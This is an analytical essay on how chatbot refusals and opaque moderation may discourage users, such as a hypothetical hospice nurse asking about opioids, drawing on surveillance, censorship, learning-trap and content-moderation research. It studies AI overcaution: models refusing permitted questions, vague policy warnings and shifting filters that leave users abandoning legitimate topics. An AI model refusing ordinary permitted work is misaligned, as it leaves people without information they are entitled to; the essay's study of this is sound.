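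*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book, describes Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his apartment, apparently because he had used a megaphone at a protest. Prosecutors later charged him, but he was not convicted. Ingram scaled back his activism, but he also withdrew from social events and declined what he called a "dream job", which probably did not protect him from the police. His case suggests that fear can make people avoid much more than the conduct that brought the threat, though it does not show how often this happens, and few chatbot users will face anything comparable.

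In *Book review*, Chen (2026) praises Penney for closing the gap between legal theory and research on behaviour, but regrets his heavy reliance on American cases. This is a weakness in a theory about norms, because norms differ between countries, while people all over the world use the same few chatbots. Chen illustrates the theory with passengers who line up at a bus stop although no law requires it. The example is helpful, but it also shows how broad the idea has become. If queueing resembles a chilling effect, researchers need another way to tell harmful conformity from good manners.

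The two theories are also difficult to tell apart with the evidence so far. Penney says deterrence cannot explain why visits to sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after people learned of mass surveillance in 2013, but Daymude and colleagues cite the same fall to illustrate their own model, in which people weigh risks rationally. A change of wording doesn't distinguish the theories either. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, notes that people who fear government punishment often express themselves differently, not just less, but people who hold back in Daymude and colleagues' model also still express themselves up to the limit.

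A better test would use a case where the theories predict different behaviour. When someone watches users but cannot punish them, calculating users have no reason to change their behaviour, but conforming users would change it anyway. The theories may also differ on the effect of uncertainty. Penney treats it as adding to the chill, but in Calfee and Craswell's analysis uncertainty can either strengthen or weaken the chill.

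### A refusal, a warning and the police

Suppose first that the chatbot tells the nurse it can't help, and nothing else happens. If she is calculating, she has little to fear. She can ask the most detailed version of her question first and remove detail until she gets an answer, which a columnist couldn't do with a libel court. If she is a conformist, the refusal might affect her more, because it leaves her uncertain and may feel like a reprimand on behalf of a large company. But it isn't aimed at her personally, and much of the research behind Penney's factors concerns pressure from other people, so it is unclear whether a machine's refusal would affect her as strongly.

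A vague warning that her message may violate the usage policy could chill her more than no information at all. It suggests that she could lose her account, which makes the possible penalty more severe, and that she is close to a limit, though she doesn't know exactly where it is. This resembles the second row of the columnist's table, where slight uncertainty makes people too careful. By Penney's factors, the warning should also have more effect than a bare refusal, because it reminds her that the company is checking her messages and it concerns something she herself wrote.

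If she believes the company might report her to the police, both theories predict a strong effect. The possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it matters, as it did with her $80,000 job. All four of Penney's factors are also present, because someone may be reading her messages, she can't tell what would trigger a report, the report would name her, and the police can arrest her. The theories differ on what would reassure her. Good evidence that such reports almost never concern nurses should calm someone who weighs the odds, but it might do little for someone who mainly dislikes the thought of an officer reading her questions.

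Since a refusal wastes only seconds, fear should arguably matter mainly where accounts or authorities are involved. Daymude and colleagues' model largely supports this. With a severity of 0.1, even perfect surveillance makes only people between 0.3 and 0.35 hold back. Fear is probably a poor explanation of why a user stops asking if she really wants the answer and understands that a refusal has no further consequences.

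The objection is weaker for questions that people barely care about. In the model, only the ratio of severity to boldness matters. If boldness falls from 2 to 0.2 along with the severity, the upper limit returns to 0.8. A trivial penalty can therefore deter a weak wish to ask, such as idle curiosity about a drug's side effects. Usually little is lost, although a person who is only mildly curious about a symptom may not know that the answer is important.

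Opaque moderation raises a more serious difficulty because the nurse can't tell whether a refusal has further consequences. She might reasonably take it as a sign that someone has read her question or marked her account. She then fears a penalty that may not exist, rather than the lost half-minute, because only the company knows that it took no further action.

A news story about a chatbot company contacting the police could also frighten a user off before she is ever refused. A study that compares users before and after their first refusal would miss her.

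## How can an occasional refusal teach a lasting habit of not asking?

People can also stop asking without being afraid. If a chatbot refuses the hospice nurse once and she concludes that it is useless for questions about opioids, she will never send the questions that would have proved her wrong. Her mistake could last for years, even if the chatbot refuses only a small share of such questions.

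### The hot stove effect

People repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they learn a lot about the options they like and very little about the ones they dislike. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Someone who overrates a chatbot keeps using it and soon discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stops using it and never finds out. According to Denrell and March, this biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options in particular.

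*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even when people try something less often rather than giving up on it completely. In one example, a learner twice tries an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If her first two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. She then averages all her results. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and about 59% are below zero. A bad start weighs more heavily than a good one because fewer later results dilute it. The bias fades with experience, so it should matter more for people who use a chatbot occasionally than for those who use it all day.

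Careful reasoning is only a partial defence. Denrell also considers learners who weigh all the evidence correctly. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case most of them are still too pessimistic, and a smaller number balance the average by overestimating by more.

### One refusal, worked through

Suppose a chatbot would answer 85% of the questions that nurses ask about opioids and refuse the other 15% at random. A new user doesn't know this. She starts with a Beta(2,1) belief, which means she estimates the answer rate as if she had already seen two answers and one refusal, or 67%. Each new answer or refusal adds one to its count. She stops asking about opioids once her estimate falls below 60%.

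| What has happened so far | Her tally (answers, refusals) | Her estimate | Does she ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2, 1 | 67% | Yes |
| A refusal | 2, 2 | 50% | No |
| An answer | 3, 1 | 75% | Yes |
| An answer, then a refusal | 3, 2 | 60% | Yes, just |
| An answer, then two refusals | 3, 3 | 50% | No |
| Two answers and two refusals, ending with a refusal | 4, 3 | 57% | No |

The 15% of users whose first question is refused quit at once. Another 2% quit after their third question and 3% after their fourth, which brings the total to about 20%. Hardly anyone quits after that, and only about 22% would ever quit even if users could go on asking forever, because those who get past the first few questions have usually seen enough answers to keep asking after a refusal. Two nurses with the same needs and the same chatbot can therefore end up with opposite habits because of how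 their first question went.

Users who make the opposite mistake, overestimating how often the chatbot answers, correct it because they keep asking. If the chatbot answered only 40% of these questions, some users would get lucky at first and continue, but about 86% of all users would have quit by the fourth question, and the rest would quit eventually.

A user who quits after one refusal may be responding reasonably. Meacham and Bergstrom (2015), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, found that even ideal learners get stuck in this way. In their model, a fox decides at each burrow it finds whether to dig. Digging gains one point if the burrow holds a rabbit and loses one if it holds a badger. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox doesn't know which environment it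 lives in, but it follows the best possible strategy, which takes account of what it could learn by digging. After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in the good environment wrongly believed they were in the bad one, while only 0.2% of those in the bad environment made the reverse mistake. A more optimistic strategy would leave fewer foxes wrongly pessimistic, but it would lower the average score because more foxes would waste effort on badgers.

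A fox loses as much from meeting a badger as it gains from catching a rabbit, whereas a chatbot user loses very little from a refusal. In Meacham and Bergstrom's model, there are fewer unjustified pessimists when failure does less harm. The nurse's example assumes a 60% threshold, which is high. If asking the chatbot takes her one minute and calling the pharmacist takes ten, it makes sense to try the chatbot first as long as its chance of answering is above 10%. With that threshold and the same starting tally, she would give up only after 18 refusals in a row.

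If the call took only 100 seconds, her threshold would be 60%. She would then lose little by quitting, since a chatbot that really answers 85% of the time would save her an average of 25 seconds per question. Sensible users therefore fall into the trap mainly when they have a good substitute. It does more harm to people who have no good substitute but underestimate what an answer is worth to them, or who dislike being turned down enough to avoid it.

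### A clear rule that refuses just as much

Now suppose that questions about maximum doses make up the same 15% of what nurses ask about opioids, and the chatbot announces that it won't answer them. A nurse who runs into this rule learns that one kind of question is off limits. She has no reason to lower her estimate for questions about side effects or storage, so she keeps asking those.

Among 1,000 nurses with 20 questions each, the 150 who quit after their first question under random refusals leave 2,850 questions unasked, and the chatbot would have answered about 2,400 of them. Under the clear rule, nurses ask every question the chatbot would answer. Unpredictable refusals therefore add harm by discouraging people from asking other questions that the chatbot would have answered.

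However, random refusals have an advantage for users who persist. Under the clear rule, nobody gets a maximum dose from the chatbot, however often they ask. If refusals are random, a nurse who resends each refused question once will get answers to almost 98% of all their questions. Persistent users may therefore prefer a chatbot that refuses at random, while users who are easily discouraged are better off with one that follows a strict but clear rule.

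The rule must be clear to the user as well as consistent. In a second version of Meacham and Bergstrom's model, the fox can listen at the burrow before it digs. In the good environment, badgers are much louder than rabbits, so noise is a reliable warning. In the bad environment, they are only slightly louder. A fox that meets a badger after a moderate noise stops digging whenever it hears that much noise again, so it has little chance to learn that such noises are usually harmless. In the good environment, 8.8% of the foxes wrongly concluded that they lived in the bad one, compared with 4.5% who made the reverse mistake. The two versions use different payoffs, so the drop from 11.1% to 8.8% doesn't measure how much a warning helps. But in the model, a learner can still mistake a world with reliable warning signs for one without them. A nurse could similarly decide that a chatbot refuses at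 random when it is following a rule she hasn't worked out.

### Retrying, hearsay and new models

The 22% figure depends on what users do after a refusal. Suppose each user sends a refused question a second time, and counts it as a refusal only if both attempts fail. If refusals are random and independent, the share who quit at their first question falls from 15% to about 2%. If the chatbot always refuses certain questions, as GPT-4.1 did with the Wikipedia page on the history of abortion, the second attempt fails too and 15% still quit.

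Other people's experiences can matter even more. A nurse who hears from colleagues about three questions the chatbot answered, and counts them as her own, starts with a tally of five answers and one refusal. Only about 1% of users who start there ever quit. A nurse who has already given up after one refusal would try again if she heard about one answer, because her estimate would return to 60%. But a nurse who hears about one refusal before asking anything starts at 50% and never sends a question.

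Hearsay helps only if people also share their successes, but a refusal probably makes a better story than a routine answer about side effects. Public ratings have a related weakness. Denrell points out that customers avoid poorly reviewed products, so those products get few new reviews and the bad reviews stay prominent.

A new model gives people a reason to start asking again. If everyone who had quit discarded the old tally and returned to the original belief, 22% of them, or about 5% of the original users, would eventually quit a second time. But they would have to notice the release and believe it changes how the chatbot treats their subject. Companies often adjust their filters without launching a new model, and a user who has stopped asking won't notice. If the answer rate rises from 85% to 99%, people who still ask about opioids will see fewer refusals, but the nurse who quit will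 still believe the rate is about 50%. If the company tightens the filter instead, the people who still ask will find out, and some of them will quit. A filter that alternates between strict and lenient could therefore lose users each time it tightens and regain few of them when it loosens.

The August 2026 loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology filter may be an example. A biologist who had stopped asking in June would have learned of the change only by reading Anthropic's announcement or hearing about it from someone else.

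### From one question to a whole topic

In the worked example, the nurse treats all questions about opioids as one category. The wider the category, the more answers she misses. A filter might block only questions that combine an opioid with a maximum dose, but she could decide that the chatbot won't discuss opioids at all, or that it won't discuss the maximum dose of anything, including paracetamol.

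Psychologists have reproduced this overgeneralisation in the laboratory. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, showed 42 adults a series of 16 blocks that were striped or spotted, in black or white. For each block, participants chose whether to put it on a machine. Most blocks earned them a star, but blocks with one combination, such as white stripes, lost them two. If they put a block aside, they learned nothing about it. Many adults who lost stars on a white striped block began to avoid everything white or everything striped. Overall, the adults tried only 59% of the rewarding blocks, and 10% of them worked out the true rule. Another 69% settled on a simpler rule that also excluded rewarding blocks.

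The true rule never varied, but these adults still failed to learn it because they had no evidence about the blocks they had put aside. When Liquin and Gopnik gave adults the kind of evidence that more adventurous children had collected, the adults learned as the children did. Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise describe how people readily learn such a rule when they find out after every choice what the item was, even if they avoided it. But chatbot users don't find out which of their unasked questions the chatbot would have answered.

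Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call these stable false beliefs "learning traps". In their experiments, people fell into the traps even when the researchers took steps that should have helped. The comparison with chatbots has limits, though. In Liquin and Gopnik's game, the loss from a bad block was twice the gain from a good one, which makes caution sensible, and the game ended after 16 blocks. A nurse can test her folk theory of the filter in a few seconds, whenever she likes. But she may never feel the need to, especially if avoiding the subject has become routine.

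### Habits under state censorship

Some of the best evidence that people can stay uninterested after a barrier disappears comes from China. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. They gave 963 of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. They also spent four months encouraging 650 of these students to read foreign news, with newsletters about blocked sites in the first two months and four quizzes in the next two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

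Free access on its own changed little. Only 55% of the students who got the subscription without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a video-streaming account at the same time activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the tool regularly read foreign news sites. The quizzes changed this, but the newsletters did not. Students who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* site to spending 5.6 minutes a week there, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep their access.

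Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students away, since $2.50 is unlikely to persuade someone who expects trouble from the government. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women also used the tool to look at pornography, although they knew that it logged their browsing. Chen and Yang conclude that an important reason for the low interest was that students underestimated the value of foreign news. Their model of the students' choice is similar to the fox model, in which someone who undervalues an option never tries it and so never learns its value. The quizzes paid students to try foreign news, which gave them a chance to learn its value.

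The newsletters had told students where to look, and they still didn't go. Yet the lesson Yang drew in an article by the American Economic Association was that "we need to tell people where to look". If chatbot users are similar to these students, announcing that a filter has become more lenient may bring few of them back unless something also prompts them to send a question. Chen and Yang judged that word of mouth had too little effect to inform the student population as a whole. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

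The experiment supports only part of the hot stove argument. It shows that a low opinion can survive the removal of a barrier, but not that refusals create that opinion. None of the students who received the tool had been using one when the study began, so most were probably not reacting to repeated failed attempts. Chen and Yang also can't rule out that the quizzes worked by building a habit rather than correcting a belief. A chatbot user who gets good answers about cooking and tax already has some idea of what an answer about opioids would be worth.

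China's block on Instagram had a very different effect. The government blocked the site on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts, who tracked 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China during that September and October. The number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% found a way around the block. One tool, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Many people then used these tools to visit sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia gained about 160,000 views.

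These people could have installed the same tools earlier, as the Open Technology Fund observes, but they did so only after losing something they used every day. Sudden need may have a similar effect. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic also led more people to get around the firewall.

Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire mainly when it is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. People who kept using Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that they knew what they were missing. A chatbot that abruptly refused all medical questions would meet the first condition but not the second, because rival chatbots are easy to find. For the same reason, a nurse who relied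 on it could switch the same day. If it refuses her only now and then, she doesn't have to look for a replacement and may just ask it a little less.

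## What happened when people learned they were watched or moderated?

The models of learning show how a setback could discourage people from asking questions. Researchers have mostly studied whether people actually hold back in settings other than AI. They have tracked what people read and searched for after news of government surveillance, and what people posted after a social media site removed something they had written.

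### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from large internet companies. In a 2016 article, Penney asked whether the news had deterred people from reading about terrorism. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism terms on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled about 81 million.

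To check that people found these topics sensitive, Penney had 415 online workers rate them from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer to that question was 2.62, which is below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical rater leaned towards reading anyway. Penney nevertheless takes the result as a sign that surveillance could chill reading. If the raters resembled Wikipedia's readers, only a minority would have stayed away.

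Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. That comparison is too crude to show a chilling effect, because the later average would also be lower if readership had been declining all along. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series. The researcher fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the second line starts lower than the first one ended, something changed suddenly. If it slopes differently, the trend changed too. In Penney's model,

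*monthly views = starting level + (earlier trend × months since the start) + sudden change + (change in trend × months since June 2013)*

and the last two terms apply only after the disclosures. His estimates for 47 of the articles were:

| Part of the model | Estimate (views a month) |
|---|---|
| Starting level, January 2012 | 2,289,153 |
| Earlier trend | Up 41,421 each month |
| Sudden change in June 2013 | Down 693,617 |
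| Change in trend | Down 67,513 each month |

Readership had been growing, then dropped by about 24% and went on falling by some 26,000 views a month.

The missing 48th article is the one on Hamas. Its views rose to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. Penney had good reason to exclude it, but his evidence for a lasting decline depends on that choice. With the article included, views still drop suddenly, by about 34%, but the change in trend is no longer statistically significant.

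Penney offers two explanations for the Hamas figures. Readers may have wanted to understand the war so much that they stopped worrying about surveillance, or the war may have brought in people who did not usually read such articles and had never worried. He can't tell which is right, because his data cover page views, not individual readers.

### How much of the drop was due to surveillance?

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views in June 2013. To separate the effect of the disclosures from this general drop, Penney narrowed his list to the 30 terrorism articles that best suited his test, mainly those raters had found most sensitive. He compared them with articles on less worrying subjects from the same government list, such as domestic security agencies, bridges and port authorities. The last column below shows the drop for the terrorism articles minus the drop for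 each group.

| Comparison group | Its drop in June 2013 | Drop in the terrorism articles | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 26% | 11 |
| 34 infrastructure articles | 2% | 26% | 24 |
| All 25 domestic security articles | About 3% | 26% | 23 |
| 23 domestic security articles, without two that had unusual months | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| The same 23, after a correction for the similarity of neighbouring months | 7% | 25% | 18 |

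The terrorism articles lost more readers than every comparison group, which supports Penney's conclusion. But the extra loss ranges from 7 to 24 points, depending on which group one considers the fairest match. In his text, Penney describes the 19% drop in the security articles as not statistically significant, but his appendix lists a p-value of 0.010. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred, and researchers usually call such a result significant. The drop was no longer significant after the correction in the last row.

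Penney also fitted a separate model to each group. A significant drop in one group and an insignificant drop in another do not prove that the two drops differ, because the second estimate may just be less precise. Testing the difference between the drops directly would have been more convincing.

Other events could have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent many people to articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures. If so, readership was unusually high in the spring and would have fallen in June anyway. Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of stories about the NSA may have distracted readers from their earlier curiosity about terrorism. That could explain a dip while the story was fresh, but it is a poor explanation for low readership a year later. The time of year may also matter, because students read less in the summer. Straight lines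 can't represent a yearly pattern, especially when the data include only one earlier summer.

The evidence for a long decline has another weakness. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices and kept rising. Some of the difference between the two trends may therefore reflect only the change in devices. This matters less for the sudden drop in June, since there was no mass switch to phones that month.

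A drop of about a tenth beyond Wikipedia's general dip is a reasonable middle estimate, and fear or discomfort about surveillance is a plausible cause. Penney could not tell which people read the same facts elsewhere and which gave up on their questions altogether, so the number who went without the information is unknown. He also could not tell which countries the readers were in.

### Google searches in several countries

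Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already looked for a similar effect in Google searches, using data on 282 search terms in eleven countries for *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures, according to The Signpost.

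Their comparison uses difference-in-differences. Suppose that after some piece of news, searches for sensitive words fall from 1,000 a day to 940, while searches for ordinary words rise from 1,000 to 1,010. If both would have changed by the same amount without the news, searches for sensitive words would also have risen to 1,010. On that assumption, the news reduced them by 70 a day, more than the raw fall of 60.

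An interrupted time series, by contrast, uses a group's own past to predict what would have happened without the event. It goes wrong if something else changes at the same time. Difference-in-differences corrects for that if the other change affects both groups equally. A summer fall in all searches would cancel out, but a fall in curiosity about terrorism after the Boston bombing would not, because it would mainly affect the sensitive words. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the event, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

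Press reports exaggerated the result. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, objected to a headline that said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It described the change as small but definite. Searches in general were still increasing, while those that might interest the government had decreased slightly. The data came from Google Trends, which reports only relative popularity, so nobody could work out how many searches had disappeared.

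Accounts differ on whether the disclosures affected searches outside the United States. StatsChat understood the early version of the paper to show a decline in the US but not in other countries. In a 2015 version, which Penney quotes, Marthews and Tucker described a longer-run effect on Google users abroad. Foreigners' searches could show what Americans would have searched for without the disclosures, but only if foreigners did not react to them. Otherwise, the comparison would hide part of the effect. Foreigners arguably had more reason to worry, since PRISM was aimed at people outside the US, and anyone in the world could read about it.

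Tucker saw many reasons to expect no effect. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, printed a note in which she acknowledged that the revelations might have been of limited interest. She is much more confident in a later chapter with Marthews, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, which argues that research since Snowden lets policymakers move from asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect to deciding what to do about it. The Google and Wikipedia findings point the same way, but both concern the same month, and Penney's Wikipedia study borrowed the government word list and much of the rating method from the Google study. If another event in early 2013 distorted one set of results, it could easily have distorted the other.

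### Evidence that little changed

Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found only small and brief reactions to Snowden's revelations about surveillance. He tracked American internet users daily from May 2013 to January 2014, mostly with data from Microsoft's Bing search engine and other records of browsing and software use. He measured the share of users who searched for particular words, so that a busy day would not be mistaken for a surge of interest.

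In the week after the first PRISM reports, the share of people searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, while the share searching for the British royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day he was born. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but returned to normal by the second week. Use of Tor, a network that conceals what people do online, increased by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks, adding at most 15,000 American users. The media kept covering surveillance for months.

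These results don't directly contradict Penney's, because Preibusch looked for people who sought information about privacy or took steps to protect it. Someone who stops reading about dirty bombs may do neither. Avoiding an article is also easier than using Tor, which takes some skill. Still, people frightened enough to avoid an encyclopedia might well have looked up how to protect themselves. Few did, which suggests that most people were not very worried.

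Preibusch also recorded larger rises in searches for "privacy" months later, of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points. These came in the same weeks as reports that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had weakened protections in Gmail and Android. Perhaps people respond more to a change in a product they use than to news about an intelligence agency, though two coincidences are weak evidence for this. If so, a chatbot's own behaviour could affect its users more than what they read about data collection.

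Polling also suggests that most people carried on mostly as before. The Los Angeles Times article *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds* (2015) describes a Pew Research Center poll in which 87% of American adults had heard of the leaks. Of those, 34% had taken at least one step to shield their information. The most common step was changing how they used passwords, which protects people from thieves more than from the NSA and doesn't require them to give up a topic. Some people displaced their activity by avoiding certain apps or search engines, or by talking in person instead of online.

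The poll and the traffic data may be compatible, because a chilling effect can noticeably reduce reading on a sensitive subject without affecting most people. If 100 people read about a topic equally often and ten of them stop, views fall by 10%, about the size of Penney's extra drop, while the other 90 can truthfully say that nothing has changed. The overall drop doesn't show whether the people who stopped were idly curious or had the most to lose.

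### Personal threats and the Dobbs ruling

Everyone heard the same news about PRISM, so the Snowden studies can't show whether some threats deter people more than others. In a 2017 survey, Penney asked American internet users how different hypothetical situations would affect what they said, searched for and shared. The situations included government surveillance, surveillance by companies, a law against cyberbullying, and a legal notice accusing them personally of copyright infringement. Respondents expected to hold back most after a personal legal notice or under government surveillance. Women and younger people were more likely to report a chilling effect, and some respondents expected to be more careful if someone they knew received a notice.

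In such a survey, a researcher can change the threat while keeping everything else the same, which a researcher cannot do with news events. But the answers are predictions. Someone imagining a legal notice is thinking hard about it at that moment and may overestimate how long she would remain careful. The ranking of the threats is probably more reliable than the number of people who said each would silence them.

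After the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, many states banned or restricted abortion, creating a real threat of prosecution. People began to worry that prosecutors could use search histories as evidence. Penney told Hendrix that he and Danielle Citron, a legal scholar who studies online abuse, had found a chilling effect after the ruling in both Google searches and Wikipedia traffic. Their finding extends the earlier work to personal health, where people may need answers urgently.

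The ruling is difficult to analyse with an interrupted time series, which works best when an event has one clear date. A draft leaked in early May, more than seven weeks before the Court issued the decision, so people may have changed their habits early. The ruling also made the information more newsworthy and more necessary, which would increase searches, so any fall would understate the effect of fear. But bans closed clinics, and a person might stop searching for a local clinic because there no longer was one, rather than out of fear.

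Comparing states with and without bans would remove the effect of national news if the news affected both groups alike. But women in states where abortion remained legal might also have become nervous, and women in states with bans had to look farther away for help. The comparison would therefore measure the additional effect of living under a ban, which includes practical needs as well as fear. It also requires data by state, which Google Trends provides. The Wikipedia counts in Penney's earlier study did not even separate readers by country.

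### After a platform removes a post

News of surveillance reaches people who have done nothing to attract surveillance. When a social media site removes a post or a chatbot refuses a request, it is responding to something a particular person wrote. Platforms hope that removals will teach people the rules, but people may also stop posting things the rules allow. A fall in the number of violations doesn't show whether this has happened.

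Suppose someone writes 20 comments a month, of which four break the rules, and the site removes one. Three things she might do next are:

| Her response | Allowed comments | Comments that break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops breaking the rules | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Posts half as much of everything | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Misunderstands the rules and drops harmless topics | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Researchers need to count allowed and forbidden posts separately. If they counted only violations, the second response would look like a success, although the commenter also gave up eight acceptable comments. The total number of posts would not distinguish the first response, which is the intended result, from the third, which is purely a chilling effect.

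Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, a site where volunteer moderators run thousands of separate communities. Only some moderators explain why they removed a post. The study found that receiving an explanation was associated with lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated accounts.

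That is encouraging for having AI systems explain their refusals, but moderators did not choose at random who got an explanation. They may have explained more often to people who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and who might have done better anyway. Communities that explain removals may also be friendlier or have clearer rules.

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A person who has just broken a rule may be having an unusually bad day, and will probably behave better tomorrow whether or not a moderator steps in. To account for this, they used moderation delays on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate community, where some users kept commenting after they broke a rule but before a moderator deleted the offending comment. If their behaviour improved only after the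 deletion, the deletion was probably the cause. They found that deletion reduced rule-breaking in the short run, but found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) makes a still better comparison, using 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores comments for how likely they are to break a rule and acts on those above a threshold. A comment just above the threshold is almost the same as one just below it, but is much more likely to be removed. Researchers can therefore compare the people who wrote the two comments almost as if the removal had been random, a method called regression discontinuity design.

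After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke fewer rules and commented less. The drop in commenting wore off sooner than the drop in rule-breaking, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, other participants also broke fewer rules. When Facebook hid a comment instead, the effects were small and statistically insignificant.

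This is the best evidence in either field that moderation can change behaviour without silencing people for long. It also covers the cases that matter most for over-refusal, since comments near the threshold are the hardest for the software to classify. However, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment, so a user who learned to disguise an insult would seem to have reformed. They also measured how much people commented, not what they commented about, so the totals could recover even if people had permanently given up a subject.

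### From public posts and page views to a private chat

Typing a question into a chatbot is more like looking something up than posting a comment, because friends and critics don't see it. The Wikipedia and Google findings suggest that the hospice nurse might still hold back from asking about an opioid. The people who stopped reading about terrorism had no audience either, but they presumably disliked the idea of an unseen observer. A chatbot company is also an observer, and it can learn more from a conversation than from a page view, because the nurse may describe her job and her patient.

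People may stop asking an AI about a topic because they expect it to refuse. That can't explain why readers stayed away from some Wikipedia articles after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, because Wikipedia did not refuse to show anyone an article. The surveillance studies would therefore give a poor estimate of the total effect of refusals, even if everyone agreed on the size of the drop in Wikipedia traffic.

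A refusal is also a more personal signal than news of mass surveillance, because it is a response to what the user wrote. Tucker explains that sceptics expect mass surveillance to have little effect because it doesn't single anyone out, while a driver who sees a police car at the roadside may panic. By Penney's ranking of threats, a refusal should therefore be more chilling than news about an agency that collects everyone's data. But it comes from a company and carries no obvious penalty, which should make it less chilling. No study here combines a personal signal with so small a threat, so the evidence can't settle whether the personal signal or the small threat matters more.

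Facebook's deletions are closer in this respect. They are personal, automatic and mild, and people soon resumed commenting. But commenters have a reason to return, because their friends are on Facebook and may be replying to them. The nurse only wants an answer, and she can get one from a pharmacist. Commenters have also usually reached some readers before a deletion, whereas someone whose question is refused gets nothing. For both reasons, a refusal might put people off for longer than a deletion does.

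The Reddit findings apply only partly to chatbots. A user who has broken a community's rule and plans to post there again can learn from an explanation what the community forbids. The nurse has broken no rule, so an explanation helps her only if it accurately shows which questions the chatbot will still answer.

Each group of studies also lacks information that the other has. The Wikipedia counts are broken down by topic but don't track individual readers, so a 10% fall could mean that a tenth of readers stopped completely or that everyone read slightly less. The Facebook data track individuals without recording their topics, so a change of subject wouldn't appear in them. If the nurse asked about diets instead of opioids, the count of opioid questions would fall by the number she used to ask, but the count of her messages would stay the same.

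## What do users think triggers moderation, and what do they do about it?

Users rarely learn why a chatbot refused a request, so what they do next depends on what they think the cause was. The hospice nurse will probably rephrase her question if she blames the word "maximum", but she may stop asking about opioids if she believes the chatbot has flagged her account. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. Most research on folk theories of software concerns social media, where programs choose which posts each person sees, but a few recent studies cover chatbots.

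### How people explain a system they can't see into

People can act on a wrong theory as firmly as on a correct one. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes a 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people thought of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on or off to hold a temperature, while others thought of it as a valve that lets out more heat the further they turn it. People who believe the valve theory will turn the dial all the way up in a cold room, which usually doesn't warm the room any faster and eventually overheats it.

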